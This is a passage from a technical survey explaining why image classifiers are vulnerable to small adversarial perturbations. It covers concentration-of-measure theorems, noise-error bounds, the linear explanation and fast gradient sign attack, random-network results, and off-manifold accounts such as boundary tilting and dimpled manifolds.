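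The classes must be separated as well as localised, because two localised classes could occupy the same small set, and then even an accurate classifier might be impossible. Suppose nearly all of each class lies in its own set, and very little of that class lies within 2e of another class's set. A classifier that labels everything within e of each set with that set's class will then withstand perturbations of size e on nearly all the data.

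Their example on the sphere shows how the theorems can fail to apply to such data. The first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with its points' distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the classifier separates the two with a flat cut. A step of 0.01 can therefore take at most a tenth of the first class across the cut, while nearly all of the second class lies far from the cut, near the equator if P is taken as a pole.

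If we instead spread the first class evenly over the surface of its cap, then with D = 500 all but a fraction of about 10^-23 of it would lie within 0.01 of the edge, for the same reason that most of a ball's volume is in a thin shell. The regions and the classifier are the same in both cases. The first version avoids this concentration near the edge because its density rises without limit towards P. This makes U infinite, so the theorem for the sphere gives no guarantee.

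This result is consistent with the earlier theorems, which all assume more spread-out data. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, but they don't show how to find it.

### Image classes at higher resolution

In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure whether real image classes are localised. They used three collections of large images: photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 dishes (Food-30), and pictures from ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator (ResynthDB). They shrank the images to several sizes to vary D while keeping the content the same.

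For each class they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and calculated its volume. They expressed the volume as exp(−λD), which shrinks exponentially as D grows even if λ is constant. λ rose with D in all three collections. Its average for the VegSeed classes was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels, which corresponds to a volume of about 10^-1,067, and 2.91 at 96 by 96.

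The exact values of λ are doubtful. At 96 by 96 pixels, D is 27,648, and a box needs more images than that to have nonzero volume. The classes had between 300 and about 4,400 images each, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues flipped, cropped, filtered and compressed the originals to make at least 30,000 per class. A box fitted to barely more images than dimensions is too thin in some directions, so part of the rise in λ probably comes from the method.

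The bound from the theorem about the cube is vacuous here, so precision hardly matters. With λ at 0.80, the formula guarantees nothing until the mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel value) reaches about 0.25, which is equivalent to changing every value by half its range. Even two images of random static differ by less, with a mean squared error of 1/6. The attacks in the study needed a mean squared error of only about 10^-4 to 10^-6, or even less.

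The theory therefore allows attacks to become either easier or harder at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on images ranging from 64 by 64 pixels (D = 12,288) to 400 by 400 (D = 480,000), using four designs, each with no defence or one of three defences. For each network, they found the mean squared error their attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images that the network had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each image size, this error fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB between the smallest and largest images. Targeted attacks still needed larger perturbations than untargeted ones, but the gap in mean squared error narrowed. They concluded that adversarial examples become easier to construct as D increases.

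That conclusion depends on the yardstick. The L2 length of a perturbation is √(D × mean squared error). D is 39 times larger at 400 by 400 than at 64 by 64, so the length increases unless the mean squared error falls by a factor of more than 39. Here are four of the networks with their figures converted to L2 length:

| Network and data | Mean squared error, 64 by 64 | Mean squared error, 400 by 400 | L2 length, 64 by 64 | L2 length, 400 by 400 |
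|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MLP, VegSeed | 1.74 × 10^-6 | 1.73 × 10^-7 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ResNet50, Food-30 | 1.35 × 10^-5 | 1.72 × 10^-6 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training, Food-30 | 3.16 × 10^-4 | 5.68 × 10^-5 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| MobileNet, ResynthDB | 7.50 × 10^-6 | 8.12 × 10^-8 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

CLIP+MLP is a small classifier on top of OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. It resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and the lengths in its row are correct only if the errors refer to the image before resizing. If they do, the length nearly doubled while the mean squared error fell tenfold. The wrong class got closer by both measures only in the last row.

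*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* considers enlarging MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. This multiplies D by b² but makes the digits no harder to tell apart. The paper proves that the limit on how robust any classifier can be grows by a factor of exactly b when measured in L2 distance, but stays the same in mean squared error. By this test, mean squared error is the fairer measure of how well a network uses its pixels, and on that measure the networks in the 2026 study did get worse. But the concentration theorems bound L2 distance, which increased for most of the networks in the table.

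The enlarged digits also suggest that the number of dimensions is not the main cause. Ordinary networks became much easier to attack as the digits grew, even though the theoretical limit did not become stricter. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theory predicts, withstanding perturbations about twice as long in L2 norm each time the image width doubled. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072) were also far more vulnerable than those trained on MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (D = 3,136), with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes this difference to the greater complexity of the photographs, which are less tightly localised than digits.

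### Errors in random noise

Experimenters can create a distribution around a real image that certainly has concentration of measure by adding Gaussian noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues took a single image and added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel value. The noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud around the image, however localised the original data may be.

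Gaussian clouds have their own isoperimetric inequality, in which a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) takes the place of the cap. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that a classifier gets a share m of the noisy copies wrong, where m is less than half. Then at least half of the copies lie within a distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

of an error. This is true of any classifier.

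If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value causes errors 1% of the time, a typical noisy copy is at most 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, from a misclassified input. The noise itself is much longer, about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, for a CIFAR-10 image.

The inequality concerns the noisy copies. The formula gives the original image's exact distance to the error set if that set is a half-space, but other error sets can be much farther away. Suppose the classifier is wrong about every point more than 5.7 from the original and right about every closer point. It would still get about 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and most copies would be close to an error, but the original would be 5.7 from the nearest one.

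Ford and colleagues tested several real networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to see whether errors in noise predict adversarial examples for clean images. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then ran an attack to find the error nearest the clean image. Most distances were close to the formula's prediction for a half-space. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted.

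In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle, when the noise had a length of about 31. A half-space with that error rate would be 0.246 from the clean picture, and the attack found a "miniature poodle" at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong class found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, about ten times closer than the half-space estimate based on the poodle errors.

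The formula also implies that, to keep a typical noisy copy at least 0.5 from an error (the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10), a classifier could get no more than about 3 in 10 million copies wrong at a noise level of 0.1. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images made far more errors. At a noise level of 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but 77.5% on test images. With an error rate of 22.5%, half of the noisy copies must be within about 0.11 of an error.

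Training a network against attacks generally reduced its errors on noisy inputs, and training it on noise made it somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken did not improve accuracy on noisy inputs, so Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences on such inputs as a quick check. One exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network, which withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no more accurate on noisy inputs. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its decision boundary, which is not close to flat.

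## Many small changes that add up along one direction

The concentration theorems make assumptions about how the data are spread that photographs do not meet. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that depends on the classifier rather than the data. If a score is a weighted sum of thousands of pixel values, an attacker can change each value slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and the effects add up.

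### The linear explanation

Suppose a classifier with two classes computes the score

w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_D x_D + b

and picks the class by whether the score is positive or negative. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most e lowers the score most by subtracting e wherever the weight is positive and adding e wherever it is negative. The score then falls by

e × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_D|)

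For example, let D = 3,072 and let every weight be either 0.018 or −0.018, so the weight vector has length 1. Changing one pixel value by 8/255 shifts the score by less than 0.0006. Changing every pixel value by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 1.74, so an image with a score of 1 ends up at −0.74, in the other class. If the attacker picks each direction at random instead, most of the changes cancel and the total shift is typically about 0.03.

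The gap between the two grows with D. Here the weight vector always has a length of 1, spread equally over the coordinates:

| D | Shift with chosen signs | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.03 |

Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to steganography, hiding a message in a picture. The faint pattern that matches the weights affects the score more than the much stronger pattern that people see.

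### The fast gradient sign attack

A neural network has no single list of weights, but near any input it has a gradient, a list of D slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate. The fast gradient sign attack treats those slopes as weights:

x′ = x + e × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Training minimises the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Finding the loss's gradient takes little compute, because training already uses the same procedure. Under an L2 limit of e, the best small step follows the gradient itself rather than its signs, and raises the loss by about e times the gradient's length.

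For a linear classifier with two classes, no attack within the L-infinity limit can do better than the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and changing each pixel value by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack adds the same pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7, and people would not recognise the pattern as related to either digit.

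"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" predicted that the attack on linear models would also work on deep networks, because designers deliberately build these networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The most common of these parts is the ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

### Chosen and random directions

Because random directions are nearly orthogonal, random noise must typically be about √D times as long as the best attack to move an input equally far towards a flat boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 55 times as long.

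An attacker can do much better than chance without full control of the direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen directions. To cross a flat boundary, this attacker's perturbation must be about √(D/m) times longer than the shortest one that would work. With 1% of the directions (31 for a CIFAR-10 image), the factor is only 10.

Training on random noise also does little to protect a classifier, because the noise rarely points in a harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with a random step of plus or minus 0.25 in each pixel value, and another on digits with random changes of up to 0.25. The fast gradient sign attack still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively. The error rate was 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on digits altered by the attack.

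### Why noise tests miss the weakness

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bounded the chance that noise reveals a nearby boundary. Suppose a flat boundary lies at a distance d from an image, and we add noise chosen uniformly from a ball of radius r. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(D/2)

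For D = 3,072, this is about 3 × 10^-28 when the noise is five times as long as the distance to the boundary, and about 10^-7 when the noise is ten times as long.

They then tested trained networks. For three image collections, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks. For each correctly classified image, they searched along the gradient for the shortest step that changed the answer. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius 2, 5 or 10 times that step. They then counted the images for which at least one random perturbation changed the answer.

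| Test images | Changed by the attack | Of those, changed by noise, radius 2× | Radius 5× | Radius 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

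(The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes.)

Noise was far weaker than the attack, but not as weak as the formula implies. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 10 times the measured distance to the boundary, the formula gives each attempt a one in ten million chance of changing the answer. At that rate, 2,000 attempts per image should change the answer for at most one image in 5,000, but they changed it for two in five. Part of the reason may be that the boundaries are not flat. The search also followed a single direction, so the nearest boundary may have been closer than the step it found. If the true distance was about 63% of that step, a flat boundary would produce the 40% in the table.

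Sutton and colleagues used two overlapping balls of radius 1, one for each class, to show how a classifier can be accurate, resistant to noise and easy to attack all at once. The classifier separates the balls with a flat cut midway between their centres. With centres only 0.2 apart, the balls would overlap almost completely in a drawing. But in D = 3,072 dimensions, nearly every point lies close to the slice through its ball's centre parallel to the cut. Almost every point is therefore about 0.1 from the cut, and the classifier gets fewer than one in ten million wrong. A step of 0.2 straight towards the cut changes the answer for practically all of them. If the points are evenly spread, random noise of length 1 changes it for only about one in 20,000.

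The margin of 0.1 hides the weakness. Sutton and colleagues also studied two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, leaving no margin. Typical points are then about 0.018 from the cut, and noise of length 1 moves them a similar distance towards or away from it. About a quarter of the points change class, and this share does not shrink as D grows. A classifier with a small margin can therefore pass a noise test that one with no margin would fail, even though an attacker can easily defeat both.

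Some noise tests are still useful. For a flat boundary and D = 3,072, noise causes errors 1% of the time when it is about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary. Ford and colleagues adjusted their noise until the error rate reached 1%, which is why they could predict the distance to the nearest error. Noise two or five times as long as a successful attack causes too few errors to measure.

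### Networks with random weights

The linear explanation does not show why a network with many layers of ReLUs should behave like a weighted sum. Several theorems explain this for networks whose weights are random, as they are before training.

The simplest case is a single random weight vector w. Its score for an input x is the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. In D dimensions, that cosine is typically about 1/√D. The distance from x to the boundary is the score divided by the length of w, so it is typically about the length of x divided by √D. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, express the same fact using the gradient, whose length times the input's length is far larger than the output. A short step against the gradient can therefore change the output's sign.

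Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended this to networks of the form

f(x) = (a_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_k ReLU(w_k·x)) / √k

Each a is 1 or −1 at random, and each w is a random vector of length about 1. For an input of length √D (55.4 when D = 3,072), each w·x follows a bell curve with variance 1. The output is typically about 0.7, because the k terms have random signs and largely cancel. The gradient is the sum of a_j w_j over the active units (those with a positive input), divided by √k, and its length is also about 0.7. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length about 1 would bring a typical output to zero, and a slightly longer one would change its sign.

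### Why the gradient barely changes

In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off. A random unit switches only if its flat boundary passes between the old and new inputs. A step of length 1 turns an input of length 55.4 by at most about one degree, or 0.018 radians, so the probability that the unit switches is 0.018/π, or about one in 170. For a typical step, the switching units change the gradient by a vector of length about 0.08, which is 11% of the gradient's length. So the slope along the step stays close to its starting value.

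This calculation covers one typical step, but the attacker chooses the step after seeing the weights, so a proof has to bound the change in the gradient over every direction at once. Bubeck and colleagues proved such a bound for ReLU networks whose number of units ranges from somewhat more than the input dimension D to a number that grows almost exponentially with a power of D. For smooth units, they show the gradient is nearly constant over any distance much shorter than √D.

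The argument in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses three bounds. The output at x is at most a, the gradient at x has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C of x. The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that ball. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign.

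Daniely and Schacham proved the first theorem in this line in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). It covers networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before, and its attack takes many tiny steps. Bubeck and colleagues needed only one step, and Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to any fixed number of layers, with few restrictions on their widths. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other kinds of units. Daniely and Mehalel's result is for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, but it requires smooth units, which excludes the ReLU.

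In most of these theorems, the perturbation's length is the input's length divided by √D, up to constants and logarithms. Daniely and Mehalel note that this is essentially the shortest possible, since even a single random weight vector requires a step of that order.

Unlike the concentration theorems, these results hold for any distribution of inputs. Daniely and Schacham point out that the results apply even when a robust classifier exists, as it must for tasks that people do reliably. But they show only that the answer changes, since a network with random weights has not learned any correct answers. They also hold only if depth is limited, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with D, a random ReLU network gives almost the same output for every input, which leaves no boundary for a small step to cross.

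### What carries over to trained networks

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so none of these proofs applies to trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether the nearly linear behaviour survives training. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28, the square root of its number of pixels (784). The theory for random networks suggests that a perturbation of length around 1 is enough to change the answer, and for most digits the attack succeeded with a length of a few units.

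*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that gradient-based training can lead to a fragile two-layer ReLU network even when a more robust network exists for the same data. In the networks it studies, each unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. The coefficients are positive for inputs from the class that the unit pushes the output towards and negative for inputs from the other class.

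Adding all the training inputs of the first class and subtracting all those of the second gives a direction in input space. If the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, moving in this direction increases the input to every unit that favours the first class and decreases the input to every unit that favours the second. Thousands of small effects add up, as they do in the linear classifier.

That condition is severe. With inputs scaled to length √D, one step of the proof requires D to be larger than the number of training inputs times the largest dot product between any two of them. For random vectors with 3,072 coordinates, the requirement allows about 20 training inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and photographs resemble each other far more than random vectors do.

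In experiments on trained networks, a few directions matter much more than the rest. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies seven sensitive directions in a 784-dimensional space without computing input gradients. Removing the part of each adversarial perturbation that lies along these directions eliminates about two thirds of its effect, while doing the same for seven random directions makes almost no difference.

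Large current models also respond to very small changes per pixel. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, three open models that describe images. Changes of 0.003 to 0.005 per pixel value, about one brightness step out of 255, degraded the descriptions. But each attack took 1,000 gradient steps, so this is not evidence that the models are close to linear over the whole perturbation.

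*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation most directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear while the same units stay active, so its input space divides into many linear regions. The paper finds that an image and the version altered by the fast gradient sign method lie in different regions, and that the attack crosses more region borders than a random step. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

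Crossing these borders rules out a strict version of the linear explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. But in the random networks above, a step can switch many units while changing the gradient by only 11%. How well a linear approximation holds therefore depends on how far the gradient turns rather than on the number of borders crossed, and that varies between networks. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained against one-step attacks can resist them and still fail against attacks that recompute the gradient several times. For those networks, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the attack that works.

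### How the weights scale with D

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the attacker's effect grows in proportion to D, because each extra coordinate adds about the same amount. This assumes that the weights keep the same average size as D grows. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues pointed out that the weights get smaller. Designers normally start a network with weights of about 1/√(number of inputs), so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much from layer to layer. The sizes of D such weights add up to about √D, so the attacker's effect grows in proportion to √D, as in the table at the start of this section.

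Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that before training, this √D growth holds for a wide range of ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to sizes up to 256 by 256 by copying each pixel into a block, and trained a network at each size. The sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew in proportion to √D, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to attacks with the same limit per pixel value. Accuracy on images that had not been attacked did not depend on image size.

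As with the enlarged MNIST digits, the images themselves don't make this growth necessary. If each pixel becomes an 8-by-8 block of copies, a network could average each block and then proceed as before. Each copy would get 1/64 of the original weight, so the sum of absolute weights would stay the same. Standard starting weights shrink only to 1/8 of their original size, so the sum becomes eight times as large. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size, and strong enough training removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

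During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the discrepancy increased with √D. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, a network's gradients may return to what they were like before training. If so, the random-network theorems describe trained networks better on new images than on training images.

The √D rule is only a rough guide for real high-resolution images. Under this rule, the mean squared error needed for an attack should fall in proportion to 1/D, or by a factor of 39 when images grow from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For the four networks compared in the previous section, the required error fell by factors between 6 and 92. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend they measured comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

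### Linear classifiers that resist attack

A linear classifier with many inputs can still be robust to small changes. For example, a classifier could separate bright images from dark ones by their average pixel value. With D pixels, each weight is 1/D and the absolute weights add up to 1, so adding e to every pixel value adds e to the score, whatever D is. If the bright and dark images are well separated in average brightness, a change of 8/255 per pixel will not change the classification. For any linear classifier with two classes, the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so a large sum does not make the classifier fragile if the scores are large too.

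Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, object that a gap between random and chosen perturbations cannot explain fragility, because even the best possible classifier has such a gap. They consider D random points in D dimensions, each with its own class. For D = 3,072, each point is about 55 from the origin and about 78 from every other point. A classifier that picks the nearest point withstands any perturbation of length up to about 39.

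They compare this with a network that has one hidden layer but, in their proof, no nonlinear units, so it is a linear map. It gives each point a logit of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, so each class's effective weight vector must be orthogonal to the other 3,071 points. Only one direction satisfies this, and a point of length 55 typically has a component of only about 1 along it. The class's logit depends only on that component, so a perturbation of at most a few units is enough to change the network's answer, however large D is.

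The nearest-point classifier is also linear. Its logit for each class is the dot product of the input with that class's point, minus half the point's squared length. Both classifiers label all D points correctly, but a perturbation about √D times shorter can change the answer of the one with badly chosen weights. Ordinary training imposes nothing nearly as strict as exact zeros for thousands of classes. But the example shows that fragility can depend on the direction of the weights as well as their size, and Gao and colleagues consider the direction more important.

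## Directions that lead away from the data

Images vary far more in some directions of the input space than in others. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) measures this with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. In MNIST, the figures are 86 and 153 out of 784.

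Training adjusts a network's answers only on the training images. This determines where the decision boundary cuts through the data, but barely constrains the boundary in directions along which images hardly vary. Several explanations of adversarial examples are based on this lack of constraint. Most assume that the data lie on a data manifold, a usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. An on-manifold perturbation moves an image along this surface, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it away from the surface.

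### A boundary almost parallel to the data

Suppose each input has two coordinates, x and y, and all the data lie on the horizontal axis, where y = 0. In one class x is between −2 and −1, and in the other it is between 1 and 2. The vertical line x = 0 separates the classes, and every data point is at least 1 unit from it.

If we now rotate the boundary around the origin until it is only 1 degree from the horizontal axis, it still crosses the axis at x = 0. Every data point stays on the same side, so no test on data like these could tell the two classifiers apart. But the point (1, 0) is now only 0.017 from the boundary. A step of 0.018 straight up changes its class without bringing it any closer to the other class's data, while an attacker who had to stay on the axis would still need a step of 1.

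In a two-dimensional drawing, random noise of length 0.018 would often cross the boundary too, but in thousands of dimensions it almost never would. Even so, as KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) points out, we can draw the adversarial examples of any two-class linear classifier in a single plane, whatever D is.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proved that if the data have no variance in the direction of the tilt, tilting multiplies every score by the same positive number and changes no labels. If the data vary a little in that direction, few labels change. In one of their examples, the standard deviation in one direction is a thousandth of that in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees away from upright changes 0.2% of the labels but reduces a typical point's distance from the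 boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" attributes the tilting of a boundary during training to overfitting. The paper tests this with linear support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, and varies the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. It measures tilt as the angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closer.

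Tanay and Griffin's simplest images were half random noise and half solid black or white. A classifier trained on them had no tilt, and changing its answer required visibly changing the solid half from black to white. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With regularisation, the classifier got 2.2% of the training images wrong and tilted by only 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, by tilting 87 degrees, and a barely visible perturbation could change its answer. On handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt.

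Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks overfit in a similar way. If so, suitable regularisation could protect them, but Tanay and Griffin did not know what kind, since the usual penalty could fail even for linear classifiers. After they rescaled the digits to have equal variance in every direction, the classifier's error rate was only 1.5%, but a change of about 10^-18 was enough to alter its answer. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance.

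### Codimension

The codimension of a data manifold is the number of dimensions of the input space minus the number along which the data vary. If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in the 98 directions above, their codimension would be 2,974. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that high codimension is a key reason adversarial examples are so common, because it gives an attacker more directions to move away from the data.

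Having many directions that lead away from the data also makes adversarial training harder. Suppose the data fill a flat square in a D-dimensional input space, and the training points form a grid just dense enough that every data point is within a distance e of one of them. If training makes the classifier correct everywhere within e of each training point, it is right on all the data. But an attacker can start from any data point and so reach any input within e of the square. The balls of radius e around the training points cover at most π/D of those inputs, which is 0.1% for D = 3,072. The fraction is so small because most of those inputs are almost the full distance e from the square, and a ball extends that far only directly above its own training point.

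This matters only if the network makes mistakes outside the balls, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested whether it does, using two parallel squares a distance of 2 apart and 450 training points. Networks trained against L2 perturbations of up to 1 still had adversarial examples at distances less than 1, and these got closer to the data as the codimension increased. Training on 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but still less robust than a classifier that copies the label of the nearest of the original 450 points, which withstood every attack.

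A second test used circles of radius 1 and 3 with the same centre. Ordinary networks again became less robust as the codimension grew. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured how many perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle they started from. The last column shows what random directions would give:

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
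|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

The angles are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, and weaker than the loss of robustness as dimensions are added. With a codimension of 500, random directions are perpendicular to the circle more reliably than the attacks were. When the codimension is 1, the perpendicular direction lies in the plane of the circles, so it can point straight at the other class.

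Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved their tradeoff between norms using two spheres with the same centre. The boundary safest against L2 perturbations is a third sphere midway between them, while the boundary safest against L-infinity perturbations comes much closer to the inner sphere in places. For radii of 1 and 1.3 and D = 500, their formula puts it 0.033 from the inner sphere at the pole, compared with 0.15 for the midway sphere. An MNIST network trained on L-infinity attacks fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks, and other researchers said it had overfitted. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree because of their result, and argue that the network had learned the boundary it was trained to learn.

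### A boundary that follows the data

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a curved version of this picture. We can think of the images as a horizontal sheet in three dimensions. They argue that training first pulls the boundary close to the whole sheet, which they call clinging. We might have expected the boundary to cut through the sheet like a wall wherever two classes meet. Training then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples require less bending than deep ones, and a steep gradient perpendicular to the sheet lets the network be confident even though the images are close to the boundary.

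If the dimpled manifold model is right, perturbations look like noise because they are perpendicular to the direction of the target class's images. Adversarial training would deepen the dimples in the decision boundary but otherwise leave it much the same.

In two- and three-dimensional simulations, Shamir and colleagues saw the boundary cling to the data and then dimple. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from the test images to the boundary while a network trained. It fell quickly during the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits their account, but the distance would also fall if the boundary approached the images in some other way. The distance was small even before training, as we would expect from the theorems about random networks.

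They also approximated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and split adversarial perturbations into two parts. In their examples, the off-manifold part was almost enough to change the answer by itself. The on-manifold part had almost no effect on the network, but it made sense to people. When a perturbation changed the answer from 8 to 2, this part began to open the loops of the 8. Attacks confined to the manifold needed much longer perturbations than unrestricted attacks, while attacks confined to off-manifold directions needed only slightly longer ones.

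A gradient pointing in a random direction would also make on-manifold perturbations longer than off-manifold ones. Shamir and colleagues say that typical autoencoders use 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the images have. By the √(D/m) rule for attackers limited to m directions, we would then expect on-manifold perturbations to be about 3 to 10 times longer than unrestricted ones, and off-manifold perturbations to be at most 5% longer. So we can't tell from this ordering alone whether the boundary stays close to the data or has no particular relation to them.

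### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved that off-manifold weaknesses exist in a special case, a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a linear combination of training inputs, so the change also lies in the subspace. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. Its dot product with every data point is zero, so it has no effect on the network's output for the data, but it does affect the output for inputs outside the subspace.

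If k of the m hidden units are active and the codimension is ℓ, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data almost certainly has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2mD))

With half the units active, D = 3,072 and a codimension of 2,974, this is 0.49. The typical length is about 0.7, almost the same as for the whole gradient of the untrained networks in the previous section.

Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that changes the network's answer. They added up the untrained parts of the weights of all units that lower the output, and subtracted those of all units that raise it. The perturbation is universal, meaning that the same direction works for every input of one class and its reverse works for every input of the other. But the proof requires the codimension to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²D), which allows at most eight hidden units in this example. They regard this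 as a limitation of their proof technique.

The theory also predicts that smaller starting weights, or a penalty that shrinks the weights at every step, will make a network more robust off the manifold. Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of starting weights in three-layer networks trained on artificial data and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Reducing the first layer's starting weights pushed the boundary away in off-manifold directions and made almost no difference within the data subspace. This is stronger evidence than the angle measurements because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

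Untrained weights and overfitting are different mechanisms. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers never tilted along directions in which the digits had no variance, because doing so could not help fit the training images. In a network that starts from random weights, training leaves the weights along those directions unchanged. Real photographs fall between the two cases. In CIFAR-10, the 2,856 directions outside the top 216 still contain 5% of the variance, so training changes the weights along them slightly. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to curved manifolds.

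### Attacks that stay on the data

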